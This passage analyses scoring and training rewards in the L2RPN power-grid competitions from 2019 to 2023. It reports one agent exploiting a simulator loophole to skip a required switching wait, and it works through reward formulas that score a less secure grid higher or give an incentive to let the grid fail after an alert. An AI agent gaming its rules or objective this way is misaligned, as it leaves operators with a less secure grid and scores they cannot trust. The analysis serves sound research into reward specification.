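The 2019 score had a different weakness as a training reward. Any overloaded line contributes zero, whether its loading is 1.05 or 1.5, so an agent gains nothing on that line by reducing an overload without removing it. The runner-up that year used its own reward, with a strong penalty for overloads.

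### Broken rules and a loophole

For the WCCI competition, L2RPN's *Competitions* page ranks only the "best compliant submissions". The one specific breach on record is a double account held by the fourth-place entrant, which Marot (2020) notes in the July 2020 slides *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world*. The NeurIPS rules banned multiple accounts, which could help a team get around the daily submission limit. They also treated any change to the game environment as cheating, but neither Marot nor the competition page reports that anyone did this.

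On a slide headed "Smart but risky strategy", Marot describes an agent that exploited the simulator without altering it. He doesn't name the agent, although the slide comes just after the winner's results. The agent disconnected overloaded lines before the automatic protection could. Under the NeurIPS settings, a line that trips automatically stays out for 12 steps, or an hour, while one that an agent switches off is available again after three. A human operator might reasonably do the same, though disconnecting a line immediately pushes its current onto other lines.

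The agent also avoided Grid2Op's required wait before switching the same line again, which is harder to defend. It did this by using two methods of disconnecting a line, changing the line's status directly and detaching one end from its busbar. The organisers had introduced the wait to represent the equipment's physical limits, which don't depend on how a command is written. The agent clearly gained from a gap between the simulator's rules and what its designers meant by them. The score didn't discourage this because it didn't penalise switching.

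Later changes to Grid2Op seem to have closed the loophole. On 3 August 2020, BDonnot (2020), an organiser, announced a new version for the NeurIPS competition and warned that some unusual actions might have a different meaning. A copy of the software's changelog hosted by Safety, a security company, lists a change to how waiting times apply when an agent switches a line through its busbar connection. Under Grid2Op's current rules, the wait depends on what an action does, however the agent expresses it. CodaLab says the August update was meant to make actions behave the same way with different power-flow solvers, so the developers may have fixed the loophole without having this agent in mind.

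### What the opponent tested

Both scores omit much the same parts of the security rules. Neither accounted for voltage or frequency, which the simulator handled. After a fault, agents had to keep the grid running but had no deadline for making it secure again. The main advance was that the NeurIPS robustness track included an opponent, which gave agents a reason to prepare for faults.

According to Omnes and colleagues, the opponent disconnected one line for four hours each day, starting at a random time. It attacked only ten of the grid's 59 lines, favouring those that were more heavily loaded than usual, and never attacked a generator. The organisers picked lines that were already subject to maintenance, so that agents would have some experience of losing them. They told entrants about the opponent in advance.

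Even for those ten lines, a random attack is a much weaker test than N-1 security. Suppose that for two hours every day, an agent leaves the grid unable to survive the loss of one of them. If the opponent picks lines and times uniformly at random, it has a 1 in 120 chance each day of hitting that line during those hours, or about 6% over a week-long scenario. An operator who checked every listed failure would find the problem on the first day.

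Omnes and colleagues ran this kind of exhaustive check on several agents. At every step of the 24 scenarios, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and recorded whether anything became overloaded, giving most weight to the worst cases. Baidu's agent did best in almost every scenario. The second- and third-placed agents did about as well as a simple baseline that only reconnects lines, a result Omnes and colleagues called "rather disappointing". In a rerun of the competition with the opponent, those two agents had scored 52 and 45, while the baseline had scored 11.

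Training with the opponent may still have helped. The WCCI competition had no opponent, and one of its best agents saw its score drop from 58 to 19 when it faced one, while the score of Baidu's NeurIPS agent dropped only from 71 to 61. The WCCI agent also did slightly worse than the other agents in the exhaustive check. But it was the only strong agent from the earlier competition that Omnes and colleagues tested, and exposure to attacks was not the only difference between it and the NeurIPS agents.

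The exhaustive check was stricter than European law in one respect. The law permits leaving lines exposed if a remedy is available in time, but the check allowed no time for one. The second- and third-placed agents may have left lines exposed because they could usually repair the damage afterwards. Omnes and colleagues suspected this strategy but left measuring it to later work.

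## The rewards that competing agents were trained on

Most teams in the competitions trained their agents on rewards for keeping line loading low, for survival, or for both. Van der Sar and colleagues collected these rewards from papers and, where a team had documented nothing, from its code. The slides for one early agent described a reward floor of −10, meant to spare the agent from "fear", but the team's code had no such floor.

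Five formulas cover most of the collection. None of them has a term for losing a component that is still in service.

### Five formulas

Write ρ (rho) for a line's loading and ρmax for the highest loading anywhere on the grid. Five of the agents used the 2019 competition score, or a scaled version of it, as a training reward:

line margin = sum over all lines of 1 − min(ρ, 1)²

This reward gives no credit for reducing an overload without clearing it. A team in the 2020 competition fixed this by subtracting 50 times the excess loading, a penalty of 2.5 points at a loading of 1.05 and 25 points at 1.5.

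Another four agents, including the runner-up in the robustness track of the NeurIPS 2020 competition, learned from the worst line alone:

maximum loading = 2 − ρmax if ρmax is below 0.95, otherwise 2 − 2ρmax

The reward drops from 1.05 to 0.10 as the worst line reaches 0.95, so the agent has a strong reason to stay below that point. But the agent gets the same reward whether ten lines are at 0.94 or one line is at 0.94 and the rest are nearly empty. A single failure is much more likely to start a cascade in the first case.

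The winner of the WCCI 2020 competition used energy losses instead:

energy loss = (total consumption ÷ total production) − 0.9

Production exceeds consumption by the amount the grid loses as heat. Losses of 2% give a reward of 0.08, and losses of 3% give 0.07. Because the formula subtracts 0.9, that one percentage point lowers the reward by an eighth rather than about a hundredth. The formula contains no thermal limits, so an overload on one line affects the reward only by increasing heat losses, or later, if the line trips and the episode ends.

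Constant survival is the simplest: 1 for each step the grid keeps running and 0 for a blackout. It ignores everything else.

The last formula comes from an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching a tree of possible moves:

AlphaZero-style = e^(−u − 0.5 × number of lines out of service)

When no line is overloaded, *u* is the amount by which ρmax exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't. If any line is overloaded, *u* is the sum of the overloaded lines' loadings. The reward is 1 when the grid is lightly loaded and every line is in service, and each line out of service multiplies it by about 0.61. In the survey's version, the reward falls from 0.61 to 0.37 as soon as one line's loading passes 1.0. *Learning to Run Power Networks* gives a version that subtracts 0.5 from each overloaded line's loading, so the reward declines smoothly at that point.

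All five formulas depend only on the present state of the grid. In the earlier example of three lines to a city, the maximum-loading reward is 1.30 at 210 MW and 1.33 at 200 MW, but the grid would survive the loss of a line only at 200 MW. None of the five includes voltage, frequency or the price of redispatch.

*Design and implementation of an environment*, the 2018 paper on the first simulator, leaves out the N-1 security criterion because checking it would take too much computation. Its proposed reward had four parts: line usage, a special value for cutting off consumers, a penalty for each switching action and a penalty for departing from the grid's reference layout. The switching penalty reflected the need for specialised teams to make such changes on site, and the layout penalty reflected the fact that dispatchers work well with a layout they know. Most later teams dropped both penalties.

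### A line that earns more when it is switched off

The 2019 score gives a disconnected line the full point for spare capacity. This flaw matters more in a training reward, because an agent that practises for thousands of hours has time to find it.

In a simple example, two parallel lines supply a town. Line A can carry 200 MW and line B 50 MW. They have equal impedance, so the town's 40 MW divides evenly between them. A's loading is 0.1 and B's is 0.4, and the line-margin reward is 0.99 + 0.84 = 1.83. If the agent switches B off, A carries all 40 MW at a loading of 0.2, which earns 0.96, and B earns 1 for carrying nothing. The total rises to 1.96, but the town now loses its supply if A fails. With both lines in service, B could have carried the full 40 MW at a loading of 0.8.

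The other rewards produce different results. The table assumes that the two lines together lose 0.4 MW as heat. When line B is out of service, all the current flows through the other line and the losses double. The third row shows part of the reward for BDQN, a 2024 agent in the survey. This part averages the spare capacity of connected lines only.

| Training reward | A and B in service | B switched off |
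|---|---|---|
| Line margin | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Maximum loading | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Average spare capacity, connected lines only | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Energy loss | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Constant survival | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero-style | 1 | 0.61 |

Three of the six rewards score the insecure grid higher. Counting only connected lines removes the point that B earns while disconnected, but the insecure grid still scores higher because B was the busier line and removing it improves the average. The energy-loss reward ranks the grids correctly, though more or less by accident, because spreading current over more lines wastes less energy. Only the AlphaZero-style reward directly penalises the disconnection.

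The same problem occurs with other limits. For any two parallel lines of equal impedance, the line-margin reward is higher with the weaker line switched off whenever the stronger line's limit is more than about 1.7 times the weaker line's, provided the stronger line can carry all the power.

Grid2Op's source code confirms that a disconnected line earns the free point, because the function never checks whether a line is in service. The written description above the code gives a different formula, the sum of the squared margins. That formula would add 0.15 for lowering a line's load from 0.3 to 0.2 but only 0.03 for lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8, the opposite of what the organisers wanted. Anyone who rebuilt the reward from this description would train an agent to relieve lightly loaded lines first.

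The risk of a blackout can outweigh the gain from switching B off, but only if A fails fairly often. If A and B are part of a 20-line grid and the other 18 lines are all at 0.4, the agent earns 16.95 points a step with B in service and 17.08 with B out. If losing A ends the episode and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent does better without B unless A fails more than about once in 45 days. The faults in the earlier redispatch example came once in 10,000 hours, or more than a year apart, which is too rare to make B worth keeping. The 2020 opponent attacked one of ten lines each day, so it hit each line about every ten days. That would have made B worth keeping if A was one of the ten.

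Grid2Op includes several rewards that penalise disconnected lines more directly. One penalises the agent for leaving lines disconnected when it could have reconnected them. Another counts bridges, which are lines whose loss would split the network. It detects the problem with lines A and B, because A becomes a bridge once B is off. It does not detect the problem with the three lines to the city, where the 210 MW grid is still insecure although no line is a bridge.

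The reward closest to N-1 security simulates the loss of one chosen line and returns the highest loading that results. Higher values are therefore worse, and an agent that maximised this reward would look for the topologies in which losing that line causes the highest loading. A trainer has to reverse the sign, but the documentation's examples, which are meant to show the syntax, pass the reward to the environment unreversed.

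Fixed rules block most of this. Since 2020 most teams have added a rule that reconnects lines, and most let the learned policy rearrange substations but not switch lines. Such a policy could still leave one end of a line alone on a busbar, so that the line counts as in service but carries almost no current. Some teams exclude these arrangements because experts consider them less stable, and this also closes the loophole. The reconnection rule is less certain to work. In the survey's experiments it reconnects a line only if a simulation shows an improvement, and if "improvement" means a lower maximum loading, B stays off.

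### Paying an agent to wait

LJNAgent, built by the company La Javaness, won the 2023 competition. According to van der Sar and colleagues, its reward was the maximum-loading formula plus 4.0 whenever the agent did nothing, with −10 for a blackout or an illegal action.

Suppose a line's loading is 1.2. If the agent does nothing, it earns 2 − 2.4 + 4.0 = 3.6, three times the 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 it would earn by lowering the maximum loading to 0.8. Within a single step, that action would earn more than doing nothing only if the loading had started above 2.4, and under Grid2Op's default rules a line above 2.0 has already tripped.

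A bonus for inaction is reasonable because every switching operation carries some risk and operators don't want an agent that rearranges substations for tiny gains. But a bonus of 4.0 is too large. The loading term falls from 2 on an empty grid to 0 when a line is exactly at its limit, so the bonus is twice that range.

But agents maximise the return over many steps, and the later steps mostly favour acting. After a successful action, the agent can do nothing at a loading of 0.8, which earns 5.2 a step:

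| Choice at a loading of 1.2 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act once, then wait | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Wait, and the line never trips | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Wait, and a blackout follows at step 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | −10 | −2.8 |

Acting has earned more reward than waiting by the third step, even if the overload never does any harm. Over a long episode, acting earns more for any discount factor above 0.6, and the survey's experiments used 0.99. Waiting still earns more if the overload would have disappeared by itself one step later. An operator may also prefer to wait in that case, since real equipment can carry a short overload.

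The table assumes that the agent gets credit for the quiet steps after its action. Whether it does depends on how training counts rewards, because LJNAgent's policy makes a decision only when a line's loading is above 0.99. If training adds up the rewards until the policy's next decision, an action that clears the overload is credited with all the rewards from the quiet period that follows, and the activation rule strengthens the incentive to act. If training counts only the steps on which the policy decides, clearing the overload stops the rewards, while waiting another step adds 3.6. The agent would then have a reason to leave the line overloaded until just before it trips. The survey doesn't record which method La Javaness used.

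As further safeguards, the finished agent tested actions in simulation, and the greedy search used a plain 2 − ρmax with no bonus. The agent also won the competition, which suggests that it wasn't leaving lines overloaded until they tripped. The exact formula is uncertain, because *Learning to Run Power Networks* describes a penalty for LJNAgent that rises in steps with the loading. The example therefore illustrates how the size of a bonus can cause problems, but it doesn't show that this agent had them.

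### Changing only the reward

Competition results can't show how much the reward matters, because the teams also differed in algorithms, action lists and fixed rules. Van der Sar and colleagues ran an experiment that held those constant. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, to train agents on a grid of 14 substations. For each of six rewards, they trained five agents with different random seeds and tested them on four-week episodes not seen in training. Then they repeated the training with an opponent that disconnects lines.

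Two of the rewards also included a bonus of 500 for completing an episode and a penalty of 300 for a blackout.

| Training reward | Trained and tested without an opponent: episodes completed | Trained with, tested without: steps survived | Trained and tested with: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line margin | 78.6% | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Line margin, +500/−300 | 81.0% | 44.9% | 5.7% |
| Maximum loading, +500/−300 | 74.8% | 46.1% | 5.9% |
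| Energy loss | 71.6% | 57.2% | 5.5% |
| Constant survival | 78.4% | 68.7% | 5.5% |
| AlphaZero-style | 75.6% | 74.2% | 6.0% |

The authors concluded that the choice of reward had a minimal effect on final performance. This seems to hold for agents that never faced an opponent. Their completion ranged from 71.6% to 81.0%, and a reward of 1 per step did as well as the line-margin formula. Other design choices mattered more. Showing the agent only line loadings raised completion from 78.6% to 92.8%, and letting it act only above 0.99 instead of 0.95 raised it to 92.6%.

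One reason may be that all six formulas mostly reward the agent for keeping the grid running. The line-margin reward is 0.84 per line when every line is at 40% of its capacity, and 0.75 when every line is at 50%. After a blackout, it is zero for the rest of the episode. An agent that still fails a fifth of its episodes can therefore gain by far the most extra reward by avoiding blackouts, whichever formula the trainer picked.

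Very little can be learned about rewards from the tests with an opponent, because no agent completed an episode. Agents trained without an opponent survived 4.3% to 4.9% of the steps, and those trained with one survived 5.5% to 6.0%, so they all failed within about 29 to 40 hours of a four-week episode. A greedy program that simulated every available action and picked the one with the lowest maximum loading survived only 9.0% of the steps, although it had completed every episode without an opponent. The test was probably too hard to separate good agents from bad ones. The paper cites other researchers who found that disabling certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to run, and it suggests repeating the experiment with a more balanced opponent.

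The results in the middle column are harder to reconcile with a minimal effect. They come from agents that trained against the opponent and then ran the grid without it. These agents survived between 44.9% and 74.2% of steps, and completion ranged from 26.2% to 58.2% across five of the rewards. The paper mentions that the AlphaZero-style agent did relatively well here but doesn't revise its conclusion.

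The two line-margin agents give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the rewards at the end of an episode. In training without an opponent, the large bonus and penalty helped slightly. In training with one, they reduced survival from 57.9% to 44.9%. A likely reason is that an agent under constant attack almost never earns the bonus of 500 and almost always incurs the penalty of 300, however well it plays. Such a penalty teaches the agent little about its own decisions, and its size can mask the smaller signals that would teach it more.

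The differences in that column may reflect how badly each run went more than the effect of its reward, because the training curves suggested to the authors that agents hardly learned at all against the opponent. Five runs per reward is also few when results vary this much. Still, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the authors': the reward made little difference to survival when training went well, and may have made a large difference when it went badly.

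The experiment also measured only survival, time spent overloaded, computing time and how far the agents changed the topology, not energy losses or N-1 security. The results therefore can't show whether an agent trained on energy losses wasted less power than the others, or whether an agent trained on the line-margin reward kept a less secure grid.

### Why a survival reward suits a tree search

*Learning to Run Power Networks*, published in August 2026, found a much larger effect. The study trained an AlphaZero-style agent on a 14-substation grid, with episodes of 8,064 steps. When a line comes close to its limit, the agent simulates a tree of possible action sequences, following the most promising branches. The study tested six rewards and averaged the best result from each of four training runs.

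| Training reward | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Survival (1 per step, 0 for a blackout or an illegal action) | 7,937 |
| AlphaZero-style | 7,485 |
| Energy loss | 6,705 |
| Four-part reward | 4,484 |

The other two rewards, both based on maximum loading, also performed poorly. The survival agent's results varied less across scenarios. Their standard deviation was 515 steps, compared with 1,323 for the agent trained on the original AlphaZero-style reward.

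The paper's explanation is that detailed rewards misdirect the search. Suppose the only way through a difficult evening is a switch that pushes a line's loading to 1.1 for five minutes, followed by another that brings all lines down to 0.7. A loading reward penalizes the first switch, so the search may abandon the branch before it reaches the second. With a survival reward, the first switch carries no penalty as long as the grid keeps running.

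That seems plausible, but the study's design could also explain the result. The agent's search picks the branch that survives the longest, and the study ranks agents by how long they survive. A survival reward matches both criteria, so it would have been surprising if a reward for low losses had won. The result is good evidence that a reward should match the objective, but it only weakly supports survival as the right objective for a grid.

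The four-part reward adds up operating cost, closeness to overload, distance from the reference layout and spare capacity, with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3. It comes from a team that finished third in both tracks of the NeurIPS 2020 competition, where agents could redispatch. It was at a disadvantage with the 2026 agent, which could only change the topology, so there was no redispatch cost for the first term to include. The team had also used a different learning algorithm. A reward that works with one learner can evidently fail with another, which fits the survey's finding that PPO did equally well with a constant survival reward and one based on line margins.

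### Where cost and security go

A survival reward avoids several of the errors in this section. It has no weights to get wrong, awards no unearned points for disconnected lines and doesn't reward an agent for waiting. But it avoids these errors by leaving out cost and almost all of security.

A survival reward ignores the cost of redispatch. To maximise it, an agent should pay power stations €300,000 an hour as readily as €3,000 if doing so reduces the chance of a blackout by one in a million. This problem doesn't arise in the 2026 study because topology actions cost almost nothing. Teams whose agents could redispatch often handled cost with a fixed order, in which the agent tried topology actions first and called a separate optimiser only if those failed. This order roughly reflects the difference in price, and it is part of the agent's objective even though it isn't in the reward.

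Whether a survival reward teaches an agent to keep the grid secure depends on the faults in the simulator. If lines can fail without warning, an ideal learner would prefer the secure grid even when faults are very rare, because nothing in the reward favors an insecure one. In that respect a survival reward is better than one based on line margins, which can give an agent more reward for an insecure grid.

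The activation rule can keep an agent from acting in advance of a fault, whatever its reward. Most agents in the survey act only when some line's loading is above a threshold, on average 0.93. In the three-line example at 210 MW, every line is at 0.7, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 does nothing. Even if its designer added a perfect N-1 term to the reward, the agent would still leave the city one fault away from a blackout. The rule is probably another reason why changing the reward made so little difference in the survey's experiment.

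The threshold also does well on the usual measure, which is how long agents survive. Van der Sar and colleagues expected that acting earlier might help against an opponent, but agents survived longest with the highest threshold they tried, 0.99. Selecting for survival in that simulator therefore favors agents that intervene at the last moment, whereas European operators often have to act before anything has failed.

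Some teams had the agent imitate an expert program for part of the training, so they didn't have to write a reward for that part. The survey suggests imitation as a way around the difficulty of designing rewards, but the agent still learns the expert's objective. The usual expert simulates each action and picks the one with the lowest maximum loading, so an agent that copies it inherits the preference for switching off line B, if that action is on its list.

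Agents can also learn security by imitation. A 2023 agent learned from a teacher that simulated each action together with the loss of each line on a list, and preferred the actions that left the grid in the best condition afterwards. The agent scored 49.12 in the setting of the NeurIPS robustness track, compared with 46.89 for the agent it was based on. Its developers had also improved the code and added a rule for returning to the reference layout, so the gain can't be attributed to the teacher alone. Still, imitation is a practical way to teach N-1 security without running every check at every step of reinforcement learning.

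A survival reward seems sensible for an agent that can only change topology in a simulator with realistic faults. If the agent can also spend money or cut off consumers, the designer has to assign a value to those actions or forbid them. RL2Grid, a later benchmark, takes the second approach by writing safety limits as constraints. In either case, the designer should treat thresholds, action lists and fallback rules as part of the specification, because a mistake in any of them can matter as much as a mistake in the reward.

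### Possible exploits and observed ones

The two worked examples show which behavior the formulas reward, but they aren't observations of trained agents. Neither the survey nor the 2026 study reports an agent that switched off lines to collect free margin or let overloads continue to collect a bonus. The agent that Marot described in 2020 avoided the required wait between switching operations by exploiting the simulator's rules, not a training reward.

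An agent that exploited its reward could easily go unnoticed, because the standard measure is survival. An agent that left line B off would survive as long as any other, provided line A never failed during the test.

A reward that keeps rising in training while survival stays flat would be one warning sign of misspecification. In the runs with an opponent, van der Sar and colleagues saw signs that agents with the maximum-loading and energy-loss rewards were still improving their reward when training stopped. They took this to mean that longer training might help, which is a more natural reading than misspecification. It would be easy to test by continuing the runs and recording at each step which lines are out of service, how much energy the grid loses and how many single failures it could not survive.

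## The 2021 to 2023 competitions: scoring warnings to the operator and use of renewables

After 2020, RTE began to score agents as assistants to human operators. In 2021, 30% of an agent's score came from warning the operator that it was about to fail. The 2022 competition had batteries and an almost carbon-free power supply. The 2023 competition scored operating cost, warnings and renewable use together.

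According to *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), the change was made because agents, though improved, were still far from perfect, so nobody would deploy them on their own and operators wouldn't trust them. RTE wanted an assistant that could recognise when it couldn't handle a situation and leave control with a person.

### The 2021 alarm

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the first competition of this kind, which drew 100 participants. The competition used the 36-substation grid from the 2020 robustness track, but the opponent now attacked at random times, about once a day.

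An agent that predicted its own failure could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble. The alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers thought that an alarm less than 10 minutes ahead would leave an operator too little time to study the problem, and that one more than an hour ahead would be too vague.

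The organizers also wanted to avoid flooding the operator with alarms, so each alarm used one point from an "attention budget". The budget held at most three points and refilled at 1.5 a day, so an agent needed 16 hours to regain each point. There was no other penalty for a false alarm.

Each scenario then earned an alarm score:

- 100 if there was no blackout, whatever alarms the agent had raised.
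- Up to 100 for a blackout with a valid alarm, depending on its timing. The agent got the full amount only if it named the right area, and about two-thirds otherwise.
- −200 for a blackout without a valid alarm.

The overall score was 0.7 times the operating-cost score plus 0.3 times the alarm score. The operating-cost score was on much the same scale as in 2020. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* has the same weights.

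### One failed week, with and without a warning

In one November scenario, the top two agents blacked out within 75 minutes of each other, more than four days into the week. The winner, xd_silly, had raised an alarm 40 minutes before its blackout. The best-timed alarm from the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, came only 10 minutes before, so it didn't count. If both had an operating score of 50 (an invented figure), their results and some alternatives would be:

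| Warning before the blackout | Alarm score | Scenario score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes ahead, right area | 100 | 65.0 |
| 40 minutes ahead, no credit for the area (xd_silly) | 64 | 54.2 |
| 15 minutes ahead, no credit for the area | 24 | 42.2 |
| 10 minutes ahead (SupremaciaChina), or none | −200 | −25.0 |

The alarm is worth 79 points in this scenario, or 3.3 points in the average over all 24.

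The printed formula is slightly different from the one the organisers seem to have used. It makes the score fall in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, which would give xd_silly 54 points here. The reported scores fit a squared curve instead:

alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − minutes of warning) / 25)²) × area factor

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, a ready-made training reward for alarms, uses the same curve. But it scores a missed alarm at −1 and a completed scenario at +1, while the competition scored them at −200 and 100. An agent trained on it would therefore learn to give missed alarms less weight, relative to completed scenarios, than they had in the competition.

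### How the best agents decided to warn

| Agent | Overall | Operating cost | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The winning agent used a neural network to predict the effects of actions and searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only if no sequence would clear an existing overload. SupremaciaChina used simpler rules based on overloads and disconnected lines, plus a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate and added a few points in validation. The third-placed agent planned with a tree search, and van der Sar and colleagues report that it also used the search to spot critical situations early.

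The top two agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. xd_silly gave valid warnings of five of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina gave valid warnings of four of its eight. Only one of these nine warnings earned full credit for identifying the area, although guessing at random among the three areas should get about three right. The agents may sometimes have named several areas in one warning, which earns no credit for location in RTE's training reward.

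Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy, because they were too imprecise about when and where they would fail. But they took the winners' high marks on both parts of the score as evidence that the competition gave teams enough incentive to work on warnings.

That evidence is weaker than it looks because the alarm score also partly measures survival. The top five agents finished in the same order on both parts, but an agent gets 100 alarm points for completing a scenario even if it gives no warnings. Completing 16 scenarios would add 67 points to its average alarm score.

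### Self-knowledge, or tactics

An agent is calibrated if it fails about 20% of the time when it puts its chance of failure at 20%. The 2021 scoring rules don't require agents to give a probability, and whether an alarm is worth raising depends on the remaining budget as well as the risk. An agent with three points should warn about fairly small risks, because a full budget can't grow, but an agent with one point left should save the alarm for a greater risk. An operator who receives an alarm therefore can't tell how likely a blackout is.

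The budget does prevent blind guessing, because even an agent that started the week with a full budget could raise only about 13 alarms, and their valid windows would cover roughly 6% of the week.

A bad agent's failures are also easier to predict. Marot and colleagues gave the same warning rules to a do-nothing agent and to an expert program that simulated its actions. Neither completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios. With a rule that warned about overloads when a line was out, the do-nothing agent gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios and the expert in 10. When the rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, the totals rose to 21 and 13. The rule didn't account for which overloads the expert was about to fix, so it raised unnecessary alarms about them.

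If every valid alarm earned 64 points, the do-nothing agent would average 31 on alarms and the expert would average −57. The expert would then need an operating score of about 38 to match the do-nothing agent.

The weights can produce stranger results in a single scenario. An agent that takes no action on the grid but warns perfectly scores 30. One that keeps the grid running until almost the end of the week, for an operating score of 79, and then fails without warning scores −4.7. Ranking the first agent higher would make sense if an operator could use its warning to prevent the blackout, but the agent gets the credit whether or not the operator could.

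An agent could even score higher by letting the grid fail sooner. Suppose it used its last available alarm 35 minutes ago and can either let the grid fail now or keep it running for another two hours. In the earlier example of a week in which the do-nothing agent fails after 504 steps, two more hours add about 0.9 points to the overall score. But the alarm would then be too old to count, so the agent would lose 90 points.

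The organisers found no sign of deliberate failure in the scenarios they examined. This is reassuring about the entries but only weak evidence that other agents would not exploit the score, because the top two agents' alarm rules seem to have been separate from the part that chose actions. An agent trained on the whole score would have more opportunity to learn to fail deliberately.

### Could a person have used the warning?

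The competition represented the operator only as a budget. An alarm changed nothing in the simulation, and nobody took over. The organisers assumed the 10-minute minimum and 35-minute ideal, and said the ideal might change in later competitions.

Thirty-five minutes may be enough to start a redispatch, depending on the power station. But the alarm gave only an area, not a cause or remedy, so the operator would have to use part of that time to diagnose the problem. The grid might also look unfamiliar by then. In one January scenario, SupremaciaChina warned 75 minutes before it failed, then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its usual layout. The organisers suspected that the agent had no plan. An operator who took over near the end would have had to understand those changes first.

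Many of the unwarned failures came soon after an attack on a high-voltage line, and the agents didn't survive long enough for an alarm to count. Agents can't know when a random attack will come, but they can work out in advance which attacks they couldn't handle, and the 2023 competition required them to do this instead.

### 2022: batteries and curtailment as costs

The 2022 score had no term for warnings. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* describes a grid with 186 lines, 62 generators and seven batteries, modelled on RTE's scenarios for a carbon-neutral France in 2050. Fossil fuels supplied less than 3% of the electricity. The organisers expected such a grid to be harder to control.

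The operating cost now included what agents did with batteries and renewable plants. The cost of changing production, including by curtailment, depended on the electricity market. Battery use had a flat price, which RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2rpn_wcci2022_scorefun* sets at €10 per megawatt-hour charged or discharged. Suppose 50 MW of wind power is overloading a line for an hour. At a market price of €60 per megawatt-hour, curtailing it would cost €3,000, while storing it and releasing it later would cost €1,000, ignoring losses in the battery. The score favoured storage in this case only because it was cheaper, since there was no separate term for renewable use.

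As in 2020, the scoring penalized blackouts far more than anything else. If the penalty was similar, an agent that couldn't yet finish the earlier one-week example could curtail about 18,000 MWh, or 11% of the electricity used that week, and lose only one point.

The organisers' own baseline agent reflects the same priorities. Its learned part could only curtail renewable plants and use batteries, and its training reward was the fraction of the scenario it survived, so the reward did not penalise either action. It scored 26.80 on the test scenarios.

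The team behind maze-rl won in 2022 with an improved tree search and a separate optimiser for redispatch. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second-placed team used a brute-force search after its learning agents failed to do better, and the third-placed agent used no learning at all. In a later study on the same grid, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), the best learned agent had an average score of 41.8, compared with 37.9 for a greedy search. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) reports a winning score of 58.98 in a remake of the competition with students and researchers.

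### 2023: which lines the agent could not afford to lose

RTE and the Paris region ran the 2023 competition on a grid of similar size, with 30% renewable power. Artelys, a company that entered, explains in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that agents had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour. Each alert was for a specific line that the opponent could attack. This comes closer to N-1 security than any earlier score, because the alerts concern failures that haven't happened.

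RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a training reward for these alerts. It looks at what happens in the 12 steps, or one hour, after an attack:

| | Alert before the attack | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

These are default values, and the competition used a separate function that may have had different ones. There is no attention budget. Instead, the agent loses points for a false alert about a line, but only if the opponent attacks that line.

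If *p* is the chance of a blackout after an attack, the agent should raise an alert when:

2p − (1 − p) > −10p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/7

An alert from an agent that has learned this reward well therefore always means that the agent estimates the risk at above about 14%. The alert tests self-knowledge better than the 2021 alarm did, but it doesn't show whether the agent estimates the risk at 20% or 90%.

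Agents still have an incentive to fail on purpose. Once an agent has raised an alert and the attack has come, it earns 2 points for a blackout and loses 1 for surviving. If it survives, it can also earn 1 point for each later attack it handles without an alert, and 1 for finishing the scenario. With no attacks left, it gets 0 in total for surviving and 2 for a blackout. An agent trained on this reward alone will probably let the grid fail, though adding a reasonable reward for survival would remove the incentive.

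The one-hour limit also means that if an agent raises no alert and the grid survives an attack for 65 minutes before blacking out, the agent earns 1 point for handling the attack and loses nothing for the blackout. Artelys describes the survival period as the time operators need to respond, but an operator who received no alert may not have known to respond. Blackouts that don't follow an attack don't affect the score either, whereas the 2021 score penalised any blackout without a valid alarm.

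An alert can at least be useful before anything goes wrong, because an operator who knows that the grid can't survive the loss of a certain line can order redispatch in advance, as the European rules may require. But the training reward doesn't require any minimum notice, so an alert sent one step before the attack earns as much as one that has been active all morning.

### How warnings decided the 2023 ranking

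The scoring code in RTE (2023) weights operating cost at 0.6, the assistant's warnings at 0.25 and renewable use at 0.15. The warning score can fall to −300 and the renewable score to −100. An assistant can offset a 10-point loss on operating cost by gaining 24 points for warnings or 40 for renewable use.

Artelys published the results of the top three:

| Agent | Overall | Operating cost | Renewables | Warnings |
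|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

The second agent ran the grid slightly more cheaply and used much more of the available renewable power. In the overall score, Artelys gained 3.0 points on the second agent through better warnings and lost 2.2 on the other two aims. The second agent would have won by 69.2 to 66.2 if the organisers had left out warnings and scaled up the other weights. Whether the ranking was right depends on how much extra curtailment is acceptable in exchange for better warnings. None of these sources explains how the organisers chose the weights.

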